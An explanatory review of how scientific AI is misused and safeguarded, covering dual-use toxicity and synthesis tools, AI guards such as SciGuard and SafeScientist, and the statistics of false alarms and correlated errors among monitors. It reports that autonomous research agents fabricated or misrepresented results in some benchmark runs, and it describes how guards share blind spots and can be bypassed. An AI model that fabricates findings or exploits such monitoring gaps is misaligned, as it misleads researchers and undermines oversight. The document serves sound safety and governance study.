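# Using AI to manage the risks of AI in science, and how scientific AI should be released and used

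## What is scientific AI, and what can go wrong with it?

Scientific AI is artificial intelligence that people use to do research. The term covers programs that predict a protein's shape, chatbots that help a biologist interpret a failed experiment, and software that plans a study, runs the analysis and drafts the paper. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. King's own group later built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and revised its probabilities based on the results.

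A program that helps a chemist may also help a poisoner, and a faulty one can hurt people even when nobody intends harm. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm from a model less likely, such as a filter on requests or a licence for users. Some researchers now propose using AI for some safeguards, to screen requests, check designs, review records of use and test results. Whether this can work depends on the kind of system and the kind of harm.

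### Kinds of system

Specialised models do one narrow job. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of building blocks. Its public database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so a biologist studying an enzyme can look up its likely shape. A toxicity predictor estimates how poisonous a molecule is from its structure, which lets a drug company drop toxic candidates early. A synthesis planner works backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials, and a chemist might use one to find a cheaper way to make a medicine.

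This category also includes biological design models, which learn from biological sequences or structures and then predict or generate new ones. One of them, ESM3, produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Most specialised models cannot hold a conversation or weigh why a user wants an answer. He, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents*, treat this as a structural limit, because the model receives a molecule but no information about the situation around it.

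General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn from text on almost every subject. They answer questions, write code and interpret images. Much of their use in science is mundane. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in which the AI must interpret raw experimental data, something a student might otherwise ask a colleague to help with.

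An agent is a language model with tools attached, so that it can act as well as answer. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines scientific agents as systems that can do tasks in a scientific domain, such as searching a biological database or performing a chemical experiment, and that plan and take the steps towards a goal by themselves. Biomni, an agent from a Stanford team, turns a plain-language request into a whole research workflow, according to *Meet Biomni* (Ling, 2026). One of its five case studies analysed data from wearable sensors, the Chinese science reporter 张 (2026) writes in *通用生物医学AI智能体可自主执行科研任务*. Other agents control equipment. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI model wrote the scripts for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

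King grades such systems from 0 to 5 by how much of the work people still do. At level 1, a person defines a single task and interprets the result. At level 3, the system chooses experiments, runs them and updates its model within limits that people set beforehand, so fewer people look at each step.

These kinds of AI can also be combined. ChemCrow, an agent from 2023, connects a language model to specialist chemistry tools, so a user can ask a question in ordinary English and get a specialised model's prediction. Such combinations are harder to safeguard. Chan and colleagues point out that the software around a language model can enable help that the model alone would have withheld.

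### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool has dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that predicts toxicity is an example. A chemist with 10,000 candidate molecules for a drug can use it to score each one, sort the list with the least toxic first, and have the laboratory work from the top. Someone looking for the most poisonous molecules could use the same software and would only have to reverse the sort.

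He and colleagues measured how well a public toxicity predictor ranks toxic molecules above others. They used the enrichment factor, which is the share of toxic molecules near the top of the ranking divided by their share in the whole list. A random order gives a factor of 1, and the predictor reached 22. The factor measures how useful the predictor is both for protecting patients and for poisoning people. Synthesis planners raise the same problem. One that He and colleagues examined produced routes with reliability scores above 0.8 to more than 1,400 toxic substances.

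Developers therefore cannot remove the harmful information and keep all of the useful information. If an engineer erased what the predictor had learned about poisons, it would pass poisonous drugs as safe. A list of forbidden substances is not enough either, since some hazardous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. Whether to fulfil a request therefore depends largely on who is asking, for what purpose, and what else they have asked for.

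### Four risks

Deliberate misuse gets the most attention of any risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which means enhancing a pathogen to study it. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, especially when skilled actors hide their motives.

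Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives a person beyond what other available sources would give. The evidence that AI gives novices uplift is much stronger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. They also cite a randomised trial of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at physical laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The usual explanation, that novices lack tacit knowledge (the skill that comes only with practice), may therefore not fully explain the result. Newer models are more accurate,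 so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do today.

Biologists distinguish biosecurity, which concerns deliberate harm, from biosafety, which concerns accidental exposure or release during legitimate research. Errors can have more serious consequences when an AI agent runs equipment. As King observes, a false sentence is merely undesirable, while a wrong command can break an instrument or create a hazard. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks, with views from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76.4 and humans scored 92.0. When it had to spot the hazard unprompted and plan a safe course of action, GPT-5.2 scored 53.7, among the best results for a model, compared with 87.3 for humans. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so these scores are out of date,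 but its drop between the two formats is still a reason for caution about judging a laboratory agent by a written exam.

Scientists in the interview study *Beyond the Desk* (2026) kept AI away from their physical experiments for a related reason. One described a setup that began with a surgery lasting about 16 hours, and losing that work would outweigh saving an hour with software.

Scientific AI can also produce wrong results, and the harm they do is harder to notice. *BixBench3* (2026) tested 13 leading models on 20 computational biology tasks, each as large as a whole research study. Average scores were 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100. Formatting errors caused part of the shortfall. Claude Opus 5, for example, did well on most tasks but lost many points on three where it formatted some of its output incorrectly.

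Judging evidence is a different skill from producing an analysis. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities that biological hypotheses were true. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the hypothesis held and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows only that 30% of such hypotheses hold and answers 0.3 every time scores 0.21. The leading models did only about as well as this kind of forecaster, mostly because they were underconfident. Training reduces this weakness. A model that Igoe and colleagues trained for calibration was 2.5 times as efficient as the best leading model at choosing the next experiment.

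Some wrong results are closer to fraud than to error. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), autonomous AI research systems fabricated or misrepresented something in 34.2% of 231 runs. The benchmark's tasks are built around traps that invite misconduct, so the rate in ordinary work may well be lower.

The last risk is damage to the scientific record, the published work that later research builds on. This harm spreads further than that of one bad analysis, because a polluted literature misleads everyone who searches it, including the AI systems that learn from it. Invented references are the easiest part of the damage to count. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Even before language models, some references matched no known work because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the excess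 over that earlier rate. They estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv let 78.8% of such references through. Of those in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published version.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University described another audit, which he led, to the Chinese reporter 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team found a much lower rate of fabricated references, about 4 per 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and 56.9 by early 2026. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive works out at roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers in August 2025, more than twenty times as many. A likely reason is that Topaz's team counted individual fabrications and had human reviewers check the findings, while a statistical excess includes everything that looks unusual. Both found a steep rise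 and little correction of affected papers. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of these papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

### Counting a safeguard's mistakes

Every safeguard that sorts harmful requests or outputs from harmless ones will flag some harmless ones (false positives) and miss some harmful ones (false negatives). The counts below are an invented example for a filter that checks 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful.

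| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, in this case 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, in this case 90 out of 288, or about 31%, so more than two thirds of the requests it flags are harmless. Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful requests are this rare, because a filter that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time.

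Precision also depends on how rare the harm is. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 harmless ones, so its precision would fall to about 4%. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem of the citation audit. This is because fabrications are rare. Ten thousand biomedical papers contain about 500,000 references, and in 2023 about four of those were fabricated. A checker that wrongly flagged one in a thousand sound references would raise about 500 false alarms to find those four.

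A developer can usually make a filter miss less harmful content by making it stricter, but it will then block more harmless content. How strict it should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and missing a recipe for a weapon does far more harm than missing a fake citation.

### How the concern developed

*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) recounts a 2022 paper in which researchers described how a drug-discovery company had reversed one function of its software so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours, the program had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic. No one made any of them, and some of the ratings were surely wrong, since Urbina, a member of the team, told Chemistry World that the predictions would include false positives. In December 2023, He and colleagues called for safeguards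 on scientific AI in general and proposed one, SciGuard, a language-model agent that stands between the user and the scientific model. In February 2024, Tang and colleagues argued that safeguarding AI agents should take priority over making them more autonomous.

At that time people worried mainly about specialised tools and what agents might become. By 2026 general models had overtaken experts on some complex biological tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Experts average about 22% on it, and the leading model in the original results scored 43.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, ran the test with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and left out the questions the model refused,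 so the score measures what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

The gap between those two now depends on safeguards. How much of the safeguarding can AI do reliably, without producing more false positives than researchers will tolerate? And which decisions must people and institutions make themselves, such as which models and data to publish, who may use the restricted capabilities, and what laboratories, journals, funders and governments owe the public?

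## Why use one AI to guard another?

A guard is any AI system that checks what goes into or comes out of another. Guards range from simple safety classifiers, which are smaller models that label a text as allowed or not, to elaborate guard agents such as SciGuard, which can also search databases and keep a record of a user's earlier requests. The argument for using guards has four premises. Scientific AI receives more requests than people can read. A guard can have specialist knowledge that a human moderator lacks. Checking a request or an answer is often easier than producing one. A guard can also be added to a model that cannot judge intent, without rebuilding the model.

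### Do the premises hold?

The big chatbots plainly receive too many requests for people to check. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use the product more often, and for more kinds of task, over time. A moderator who spent one minute on each of 100 million requests would need about 950 working years. AI can work at this scale, and one review covered 133 million stored exchanges. Volume matters much less for a specialised tool. If a university offers a synthesis planner to 200 chemists, a safety officer could read the unusual requests personally. Tang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a committee of human experts might approve each use of a critical tool, which is realistic only where such uses are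 few.

In chemistry, one advantage of an AI guard is specialist knowledge. A request may identify a substance by its common name, its systematic name or a SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that encodes its structure. Few moderators could tell from the string whether the substance is a solvent or a poison. He et al. argue that a language model with access to hazard databases and legal texts can do this, and can also follow rules that change over time and differ between countries. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies similar reasoning to companies that make DNA to order. These companies check orders against lists of known dangerous sequences, and CSIS expects the lists to miss more and more AI-generated designs. It wants AI to assess what a sequence does, whether or not it is listed.

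Researchers disagree about whether a guard needs special training to have this knowledge. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general models such as GPT-4 detected misuse better than the specialised guard products on the market. However, a specialised guard did best in *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a comparison by the guard's developers that set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. The guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best model caught 66.1%. DeepSeek, a general model, had almost the same F1 score (a single number combining precision and sensitivity) as the Iris guard, but it caught only 46.6% under the 5% limit. Special training may therefore matter most when a guard has to keep its false alarms low.

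The claim that checking is easier than producing has some support. A reviewer can reject a plan to mix two incompatible chemicals without being able to design a better synthesis, and a guard can recognise a dangerous question without knowing the answer. But the finding that stronger general models make better guards suggests that checking still takes much of the same knowledge. A small, cheap guard may miss a hazard in an advanced design because it cannot understand the design. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* warns that AI may one day produce results too complex for any person to verify. People would then need AI checkers more but be less able to tell whether the checkers are right.

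The last premise is that the guard sits between the user and the scientific model, as in the design by He and colleagues. The model stays unchanged, so it keeps the knowledge of hazards that legitimate work needs. A laboratory can also update the guard when a regulation changes, or put the same guard in front of several models. This works only if the user has no other way to reach the model.

### When harm is rare

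The best-known statistical objection to AI guards is that harmful requests are so rare that false alarms far outnumber true ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The guard then raises 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct.

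Existing guards are far less accurate than the invented one. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a research guard called HERALD wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the underlying model. At that rate the service would have more than a million false alarms. The rate varied with the type of prompt, from zero for code and school mathematics to between 3% and 6% for a set of general instructions. At the 5% limit in the Iris test, the service would have 5 million false alarms and about 79 true ones.

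Evaluators often cannot tell whether a guard is good enough, because their tests are too small. *SITO* (2026) examined a commercial text-safety tool on harmless messages that resembled harmful ones. If 1% of messages were harmful, far more than in the invented example, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in three of the tool's categories, including bullying. In three other categories the tool made no false flags, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so the true false-flag rate could still be as high as 3.2%. Showing that a guard's false-flag rate is below 0.1% would take at least 3,000 harmless cases without an error.

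Defenders of AI guards can reply that a flag can be useful without being proof. In the invented example, the guard narrows 100 million requests to about 100,000. Spending five minutes reviewing each of those would take about five working years, compared with 950 for a quick look at every request. The objection does rule out treating a flag as evidence of guilt, since 999 of every 1,000 flagged requests are innocent. A service should therefore match its response to the quality of the evidence. Sending a flagged question to a less capable model (a fallback) is a small inconvenience to an innocent user, while closing their account or calling the police may do them serious harm.

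A service can also check only the topics where harmful requests are more common. If all 100 harmful requests were among 1 million questions about pathogens, and the guard checked only those questions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 9% of its flags would be correct. But all the false alarms would then affect people who study pathogens, most of whom have good reasons to ask.

### Two guards with the same blind spots

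A second guard could remove most of the false alarms if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and checks everything the first one flagged. It would wrongly confirm 0.1% of the 100,000 false alarms, or about 100, and correctly confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms. About half the remaining flags would be correct.

This improvement depends almost entirely on the word "independent". Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate of shared errors is

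*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is *ρ* × 0.000999. Even a slight correlation makes the second term larger. The table applies the formula to the invented service.

| | False alarms | True alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
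|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| Two guards, independent errors | 100 | 98 | 49% |
| Two guards, correlation 0.01 | 1,100 | 98 | 8% |
| Two guards, correlation 0.26 | 26,000 | 98 | 0.4% |
| Two guards, correlation 0.36 | 36,000 | 98 | 0.3% |

The last two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. Using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, they found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Those models judged facts rather than requests and erred far more often than the invented guards, so the correlation between real guards could be higher or lower. But the row for 0.01 shows that almost any correlation would spoil the result.

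Guards are also likely to share false alarms because they learn from much the same text. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus has to contain words that look alarming, so if one AI flags it, a second probably will too.

Using models from different companies helps only modestly. In the invented example, it would reduce 36,000 false alarms to 26,000, still 260 times as many as if the models' errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues saw even less benefit in their tests, where individual error rates mattered more. Two models accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time if they came from the same family and 8.9% if they came from different families. Company names are also an unreliable guide to how different two models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, that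 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Shared errors also let more harmful requests through. Suppose a guard misses one harmful request in 100 and the model behind it would answer one in 100. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 10,000 gets an answer, but if they fail on exactly the same requests, one in 100 does. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that guards tend to miss the same requests as the model they protect, and that 15 of 21 pairs of guards failed together more often than expected by chance.

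Adding still more guards helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into the equivalent number of independent votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation. On the main dataset *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On the two other datasets of this kind, the best single judge beat the panel.

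Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, are the most direct sceptics of using one AI to check another. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so they expect the problem to grow. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. If the best guards are strong general models, they are also the most likely to share the errors of the strong general model they check.

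The most promising answer is to use a different kind of check for the second one. A database of controlled substances makes mistakes, but they have little to do with how alarming a question sounds. People also differ from AI models and from one another. Human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 on Kohli's measure of independent votes, while the AI panel scored 2.2 to 2.5. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Reviewing the 26,000 false alarms in the table would take one person a little over a working year, at five minutes each. Reviewers should probably judge each request before seeing the guard's verdict, or their errors may start to follow the guard's.

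Operators can also measure some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposing statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, so that exactly one statement in each pair is true. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. The method gives a minimum for shared error, which can be well below the true amount. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

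### Judging intent

A guard often cannot determine why someone is asking. The same question about how a toxin acts may come from a student, a doctor or a poisoner. SciGuard has this limitation, according to He and colleagues, because its judgements depend partly on what users tell it, and users may be vague or lie. Tang and colleagues add that a person can divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. Some people have not settled on a purpose at all. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring in more hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories, whose intent may be benign or ambiguous but whose work can still cause an accident.

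The problem is older than AI guards. Edward You, who moved to FBI headquarters in 2008 to work on biosecurity policy, describes it in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (October 2026), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He helped with the US government's 2010 guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The group asked what people were ordering and with what intent. It produced lists and screening methods for the first question but did much less about the second, which required understanding human behaviour. In hindsight, he would have invited more people, including experts in logistics and customer-vendor relations.

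It is hard to judge intent from a single request, but context such as a customer's past orders, employer and delivery address may help. A guard agent with memory can look for patterns across weeks of requests that a moderator reading one message at a time would miss. But it can do this only within one service, and banks, universities and shipping companies hold much of the most useful information. A better guard also wouldn't settle whether a company that sells scientific AI should collect such information about its users, which is partly a question of privacy.

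In his essay, Edward You mainly argues that AI deserves at least as much attention as a source of biosecurity solutions as it does as a threat. Others had begun to give these solutions some attention, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) has a chapter on promoting and protecting AI-enabled innovation for biosecurity. You's argument does not depend on AI guards being reliable enough to work alone, because AI can help a human investigator who makes the final decision.

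### Outside the guard's reach

A guard checks only what passes through it. Someone who downloads a model with open weights, whose developer has published its parameters, can run it on a private computer with no guard. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks the biological risk from such models is largely neglected. A guard on a company's service also does nothing about a stolen sample or a laboratory that never uses AI.

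The usual reply is that a guard should be one layer of several. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Kennedy School, covers general AI models under prevention, along with controls on biological data and the screening of DNA orders. Further chapters cover detecting outbreaks, tracing who caused an attack, responding to it and recovering. Someone who avoids every AI guard may still have to order DNA from a company that screens its customers. But layers add protection only if they fail for different reasons. If DNA companies and AI developers used the same model to screen requests, a threat the model couldn't recognize could get past both.

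### Who is responsible?

If a guard approves a request that leads to an accident, the user, the laboratory, the guard's developer and the scientific model's developer can each blame another. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* finds the existing ethical and legal rules for research poorly suited to AI agents, and urges laboratories and journals to decide which tasks nobody should automate. This is becoming a practical problem. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, but the person who requests an experiment does not have to know how to do it, and so may be unable to notice a guard's mistake.

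Tang and colleagues offer the fullest reply, a three-part framework in which AI guards have a limited role. The first part is human regulation. Developers would need certification, as car manufacturers do, and users would have to train and pass a test to get a licence. In the 2024 version of the proposal, every session would be logged under the user's licence number, auditors would review the logs, and irresponsible users could lose their licences. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature Communications*, is less strict. Institutions would keep primary control, and outside monitors would receive mainly anonymised patterns of use, with detailed review only for critical incidents. This protects a laboratory's unpublished ideas but makes it harder for outsiders to notice one person's suspicious series of requests.

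The second part, agent alignment, means training the scientific agent itself to act safely. Tang and colleagues want agents to learn from records of how experts carry out research, though these are scarce because scientists publish their results but seldom every step they took. The agents would also get feedback on whole sequences of actions, because steps that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent would start with low-risk tasks and gain more freedom as it met safety standards.

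Agent regulation, the remaining part, limits what an agent can do, however good its judgement is. A developer might let it read files but not change them, or make it simulate an experiment before running it. Agent regulation also includes AI guards, in the form of "critic models" that check another system's output. Tang and colleagues name SciGuard as a rare example of a specialised safeguard for scientific agents and call for more, but they do not believe any single technical solution can deal with every vulnerability.

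He and colleagues would agree with much of this, and they describe their own guard as an initial step. They differ from Tang and colleagues mainly in what they would do while guards are still imperfect. He and colleagues want to keep powerful tools available behind a guard, whereas Tang and colleagues would restrict autonomous work to well-understood, lower-risk tasks and add expert supervision elsewhere, accepting that more thorough checks slow research. The evidence on shared errors supports this caution for the most dangerous requests, where one miss could do great harm and a second AI may well miss the same thing. For the great majority of requests, an AI guard is the only practical check, and a mistake usually does little harm.

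## How does a guard agent between the user and a scientific model work?

Unlike a safety classifier, a guard agent can investigate a request before it decides. It can look up the chemical, run a prediction, read a regulation or ask the user what the work is for. SciGuard, which He and colleagues built for chemistry, can do all of these. They call it a proof of concept and tested it with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral, which are general language models from 2023 and 2024.

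### One request, step by step

The language model inside SciGuard starts with about 1,500 words of standing instructions. These contain broad principles (for example, that answers should be legal and accurate), more specific guidelines, and worked examples. SciGuard can search PubChem (a public catalogue of chemicals), legal documents, lists of hazardous substances, and the record of the user's earlier requests. Its tools are specialised models that plan syntheses, predict toxicity and predict what a reaction will produce.

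He and colleagues illustrate the process with a harmless question, whether aspirin can pass from the blood into the brain:

1. The language model works out what the user wants and writes a plan.
2. It looks up aspirin's structure, because the prediction tool accepts only structures.
3. It checks the structure for hazards.
4. It sends the structure to a model that predicts whether a molecule can cross the barrier between blood and brain.
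5. It reads the prediction, decides whether it needs another step and, if not, writes the answer.

The user sees only the final answer. This makes it harder to use the guard as a source of raw predictions, but the system can still log every step for an auditor. Most harmless questions need no tools and take 1 or 2 seconds longer than they would without SciGuard. Each tool adds 2 to 5 seconds, so three tools might add 6 to 15 seconds.

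The hazard check looks for close relatives of listed substances as well as exact matches. Software first turns each molecule into a "fingerprint", a list of the structural features it contains. One common way to compare two fingerprints is the Tanimoto similarity,

*c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of features in the two molecules and *c* is the number they share. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Identical fingerprints score 1.

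Similar molecules can have very different effects. Methanol is poisonous, and the ethanol in drinks differs from it by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. He and colleagues gave SciGuard five pairs of this kind, and it described the differences correctly each time. All the substances were well known, so the test mainly showed that SciGuard can find the right database entry. It is weak evidence of how SciGuard would handle molecules that nobody has studied.

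Under its guidelines, SciGuard should refuse a plainly harmful request. If the topic is risky but the request is not harmful in itself, it should ask about the user's purpose. For highly sensitive substances, it should lean towards refusal unless the purpose is clearly reasonable. SciGuard might therefore ask a pest-control company why it wants to know an insecticide's toxicity before answering. The user may lie, but SciGuard can compare the reply with earlier requests and become stricter if they are inconsistent.

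### How much did SciGuard help?

He and colleagues tested SciGuard on their own benchmark, SciMT. It has 432 malicious queries, drafted by an AI and edited by people. Of these, 177 mention no particular substance. The other 255 identify one by its common name, systematic name or SMILES string, so a guard that only recognises familiar names will fail many of them. SciMT also has 115 harmless queries, 70 multiple-choice questions on law, and a test of scientific knowledge, including protective equipment and chemical spills. GPT-4 scored the answers to the malicious queries for harmlessness, from 1 (directly encourages danger) to 5 (completely harmless).

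| | Harmlessness (1 to 5) | Law | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.89 | 68.57% | 87.50% |
| ChemCrow with GPT-4 | 4.92 | 70.00% | 80.00% |
| SciGuard with GPT-4 | 5.00 | 84.29% | 90.00% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 4.98 | 64.29% | 75.00% |
| SciGuard with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.00 | 87.14% | 88.75% |
| Mixtral alone | 4.63 | 40.00% | 63.75% |
| SciGuard with Mixtral | 4.91 | 72.86% | 70.00% |

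The improvement on legal questions is the most convincing. With SciGuard, GPT-4 answers 11 more of the 70 questions correctly. SciGuard finds relevant passages of legislation and adds them to the question before the language model answers. When He and colleagues switched this retrieval off, the score fell to 64.29%, lower than GPT-4's score without SciGuard. GPT-4's improvement on science questions is much smaller, from 87.5% to 90%. These percentages fit a test of 80 questions, which would make the improvement two more correct answers.

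GPT-4 and Gemini had almost no room to improve on harmlessness. Averages this close to the maximum are also hard to interpret. If the rest of its 432 answers were perfect, GPT-4's average of 4.89 could mean that 48 answers had a small potential for misuse (a score of 4) or that 16 contained potentially harmful information (a score of 2), which would be much more worrying. Mixtral had more room to improve, and SciGuard raised its score from 4.63 to 4.91. GPT-4 scored about the same without a guard, so switching from Mixtral to GPT-4 would have helped about as much as adding SciGuard.

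ChemCrow shows the limits of a few fixed checks. It screens for chemical weapons and explosives, but it scored only slightly better than GPT-4 alone. In one demonstration, it ran both checks and then helped plan the synthesis of an illegal drug, which is neither a weapon nor an explosive.

Much of SciGuard's protection may come from its written instructions, because its harmlessness score dropped noticeably when He and colleagues removed the principles and guidelines. On adversarial prompts, SciGuard with GPT-4 scored a perfect 5.00, but so did GPT-4 with only a short reminder to behave responsibly. The databases and tools clearly add knowledge, but there is less evidence that they add safety.

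The scoring may also be biased towards SciGuard, because the judge was the same version of GPT-4 that ran inside it, and AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them. Three people checked the judge by scoring 60 of the answers, and their scores correlated fairly well with the judge's. However, all 60 answers came from six systems other than SciGuard.

A guard can get a perfect harmlessness score by refusing everything, so He and colleagues also measured helpfulness on the 115 harmless queries. SciGuard averaged 4.7 out of 5, GPT-4 alone averaged 4.4, and a program that refused every request got 1.0. SciGuard refused none of these queries outright, but they were about common topics in chemistry and biology. A guard is more likely to wrongly refuse a legitimate question that sounds dangerous, as toxicologists' questions often do. The helpfulness score also doesn't measure whether an answer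 is correct. Llama-2-13B, a small model from Meta, scored 4.9 for helpfulness but got only 55% of the science questions right.

Another result suggests that SciGuard may overlook less obvious hazards. He and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions on chemical security from a public test of hazardous knowledge and told it to answer at random if a question could involve dangerous information. A system that treated every question as dangerous would score about 25%. GPT-4 scored 69% and SciGuard scored 43%, so SciGuard must have tried to answer many of the questions correctly, though some of them may have covered harmless background knowledge.

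SciMT scores each answer separately, so it does not test whether SciGuard can notice a suspicious series of requests. This omission matters because memory is one of the main advantages of a guard agent over a simple classifier.

### Four guards in one system

An AI system that carries out a whole research project can go wrong long after it has accepted the request. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) puts guards at four points in such a system. A prompt monitor screens the user's request and can pass it, reject it, or let it through with a warning if the research is risky but worthwhile. A second guard joins the discussion in which several AI agents develop an idea, and objects if the idea becomes unsafe. A third checks how the system uses scientific instruments, and an ethics reviewer revises the finished paper.

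Zhu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, with 240 risky tasks in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, materials science and information science. Each field has ten tasks for each of four kinds of risk. The user may openly intend harm, hide a harmful purpose, cause harm by accident, or want something ordinary that is hazardous to carry out. Another 120 scenarios test the use of 30 simulated instruments, such as a chemical reactor whose temperature the AI must set.

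The main result is that SafeScientist scored 35% higher for safety than other AI research systems. The comparison used 20 biology tasks, for which the systems reviewed the literature and wrote a paper but ran no experiments. GPT-4o scored the papers. AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory each averaged 2.45 out of 5 for safety, and SafeScientist without its prompt monitor averaged 3.30.

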